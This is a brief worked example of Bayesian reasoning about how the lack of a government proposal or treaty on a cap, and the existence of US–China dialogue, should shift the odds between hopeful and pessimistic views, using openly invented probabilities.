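Whether governments have taken earlier steps towards a treaty can be better evidence than whether they have signed one. Suppose the chance that some government would have formally proposed a cap by now was 30% on the hopeful view and 5% on the pessimistic view. The lack of a proposal would then be 1.36 times as likely on the pessimistic view (0.95 / 0.7), which would raise the probability of that view from 50% to 58%. The lack of a treaty would add nothing to this, because there could hardly be a treaty without a proposal.

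The dialogue between Washington and Beijing is evidence against pessimism if hopeful people were more likely to expect it. If they gave it a 60% chance and pessimists gave it 40%, it favours hope by 1.5 to 1. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the estimate for pessimism would end at about 48%, slightly below where it began. All of these probabilities are invented, and a pessimist could fairly reply that they expected talks without limits. In that case the dialogue would not favour either view, and the estimate would stay at 58%.
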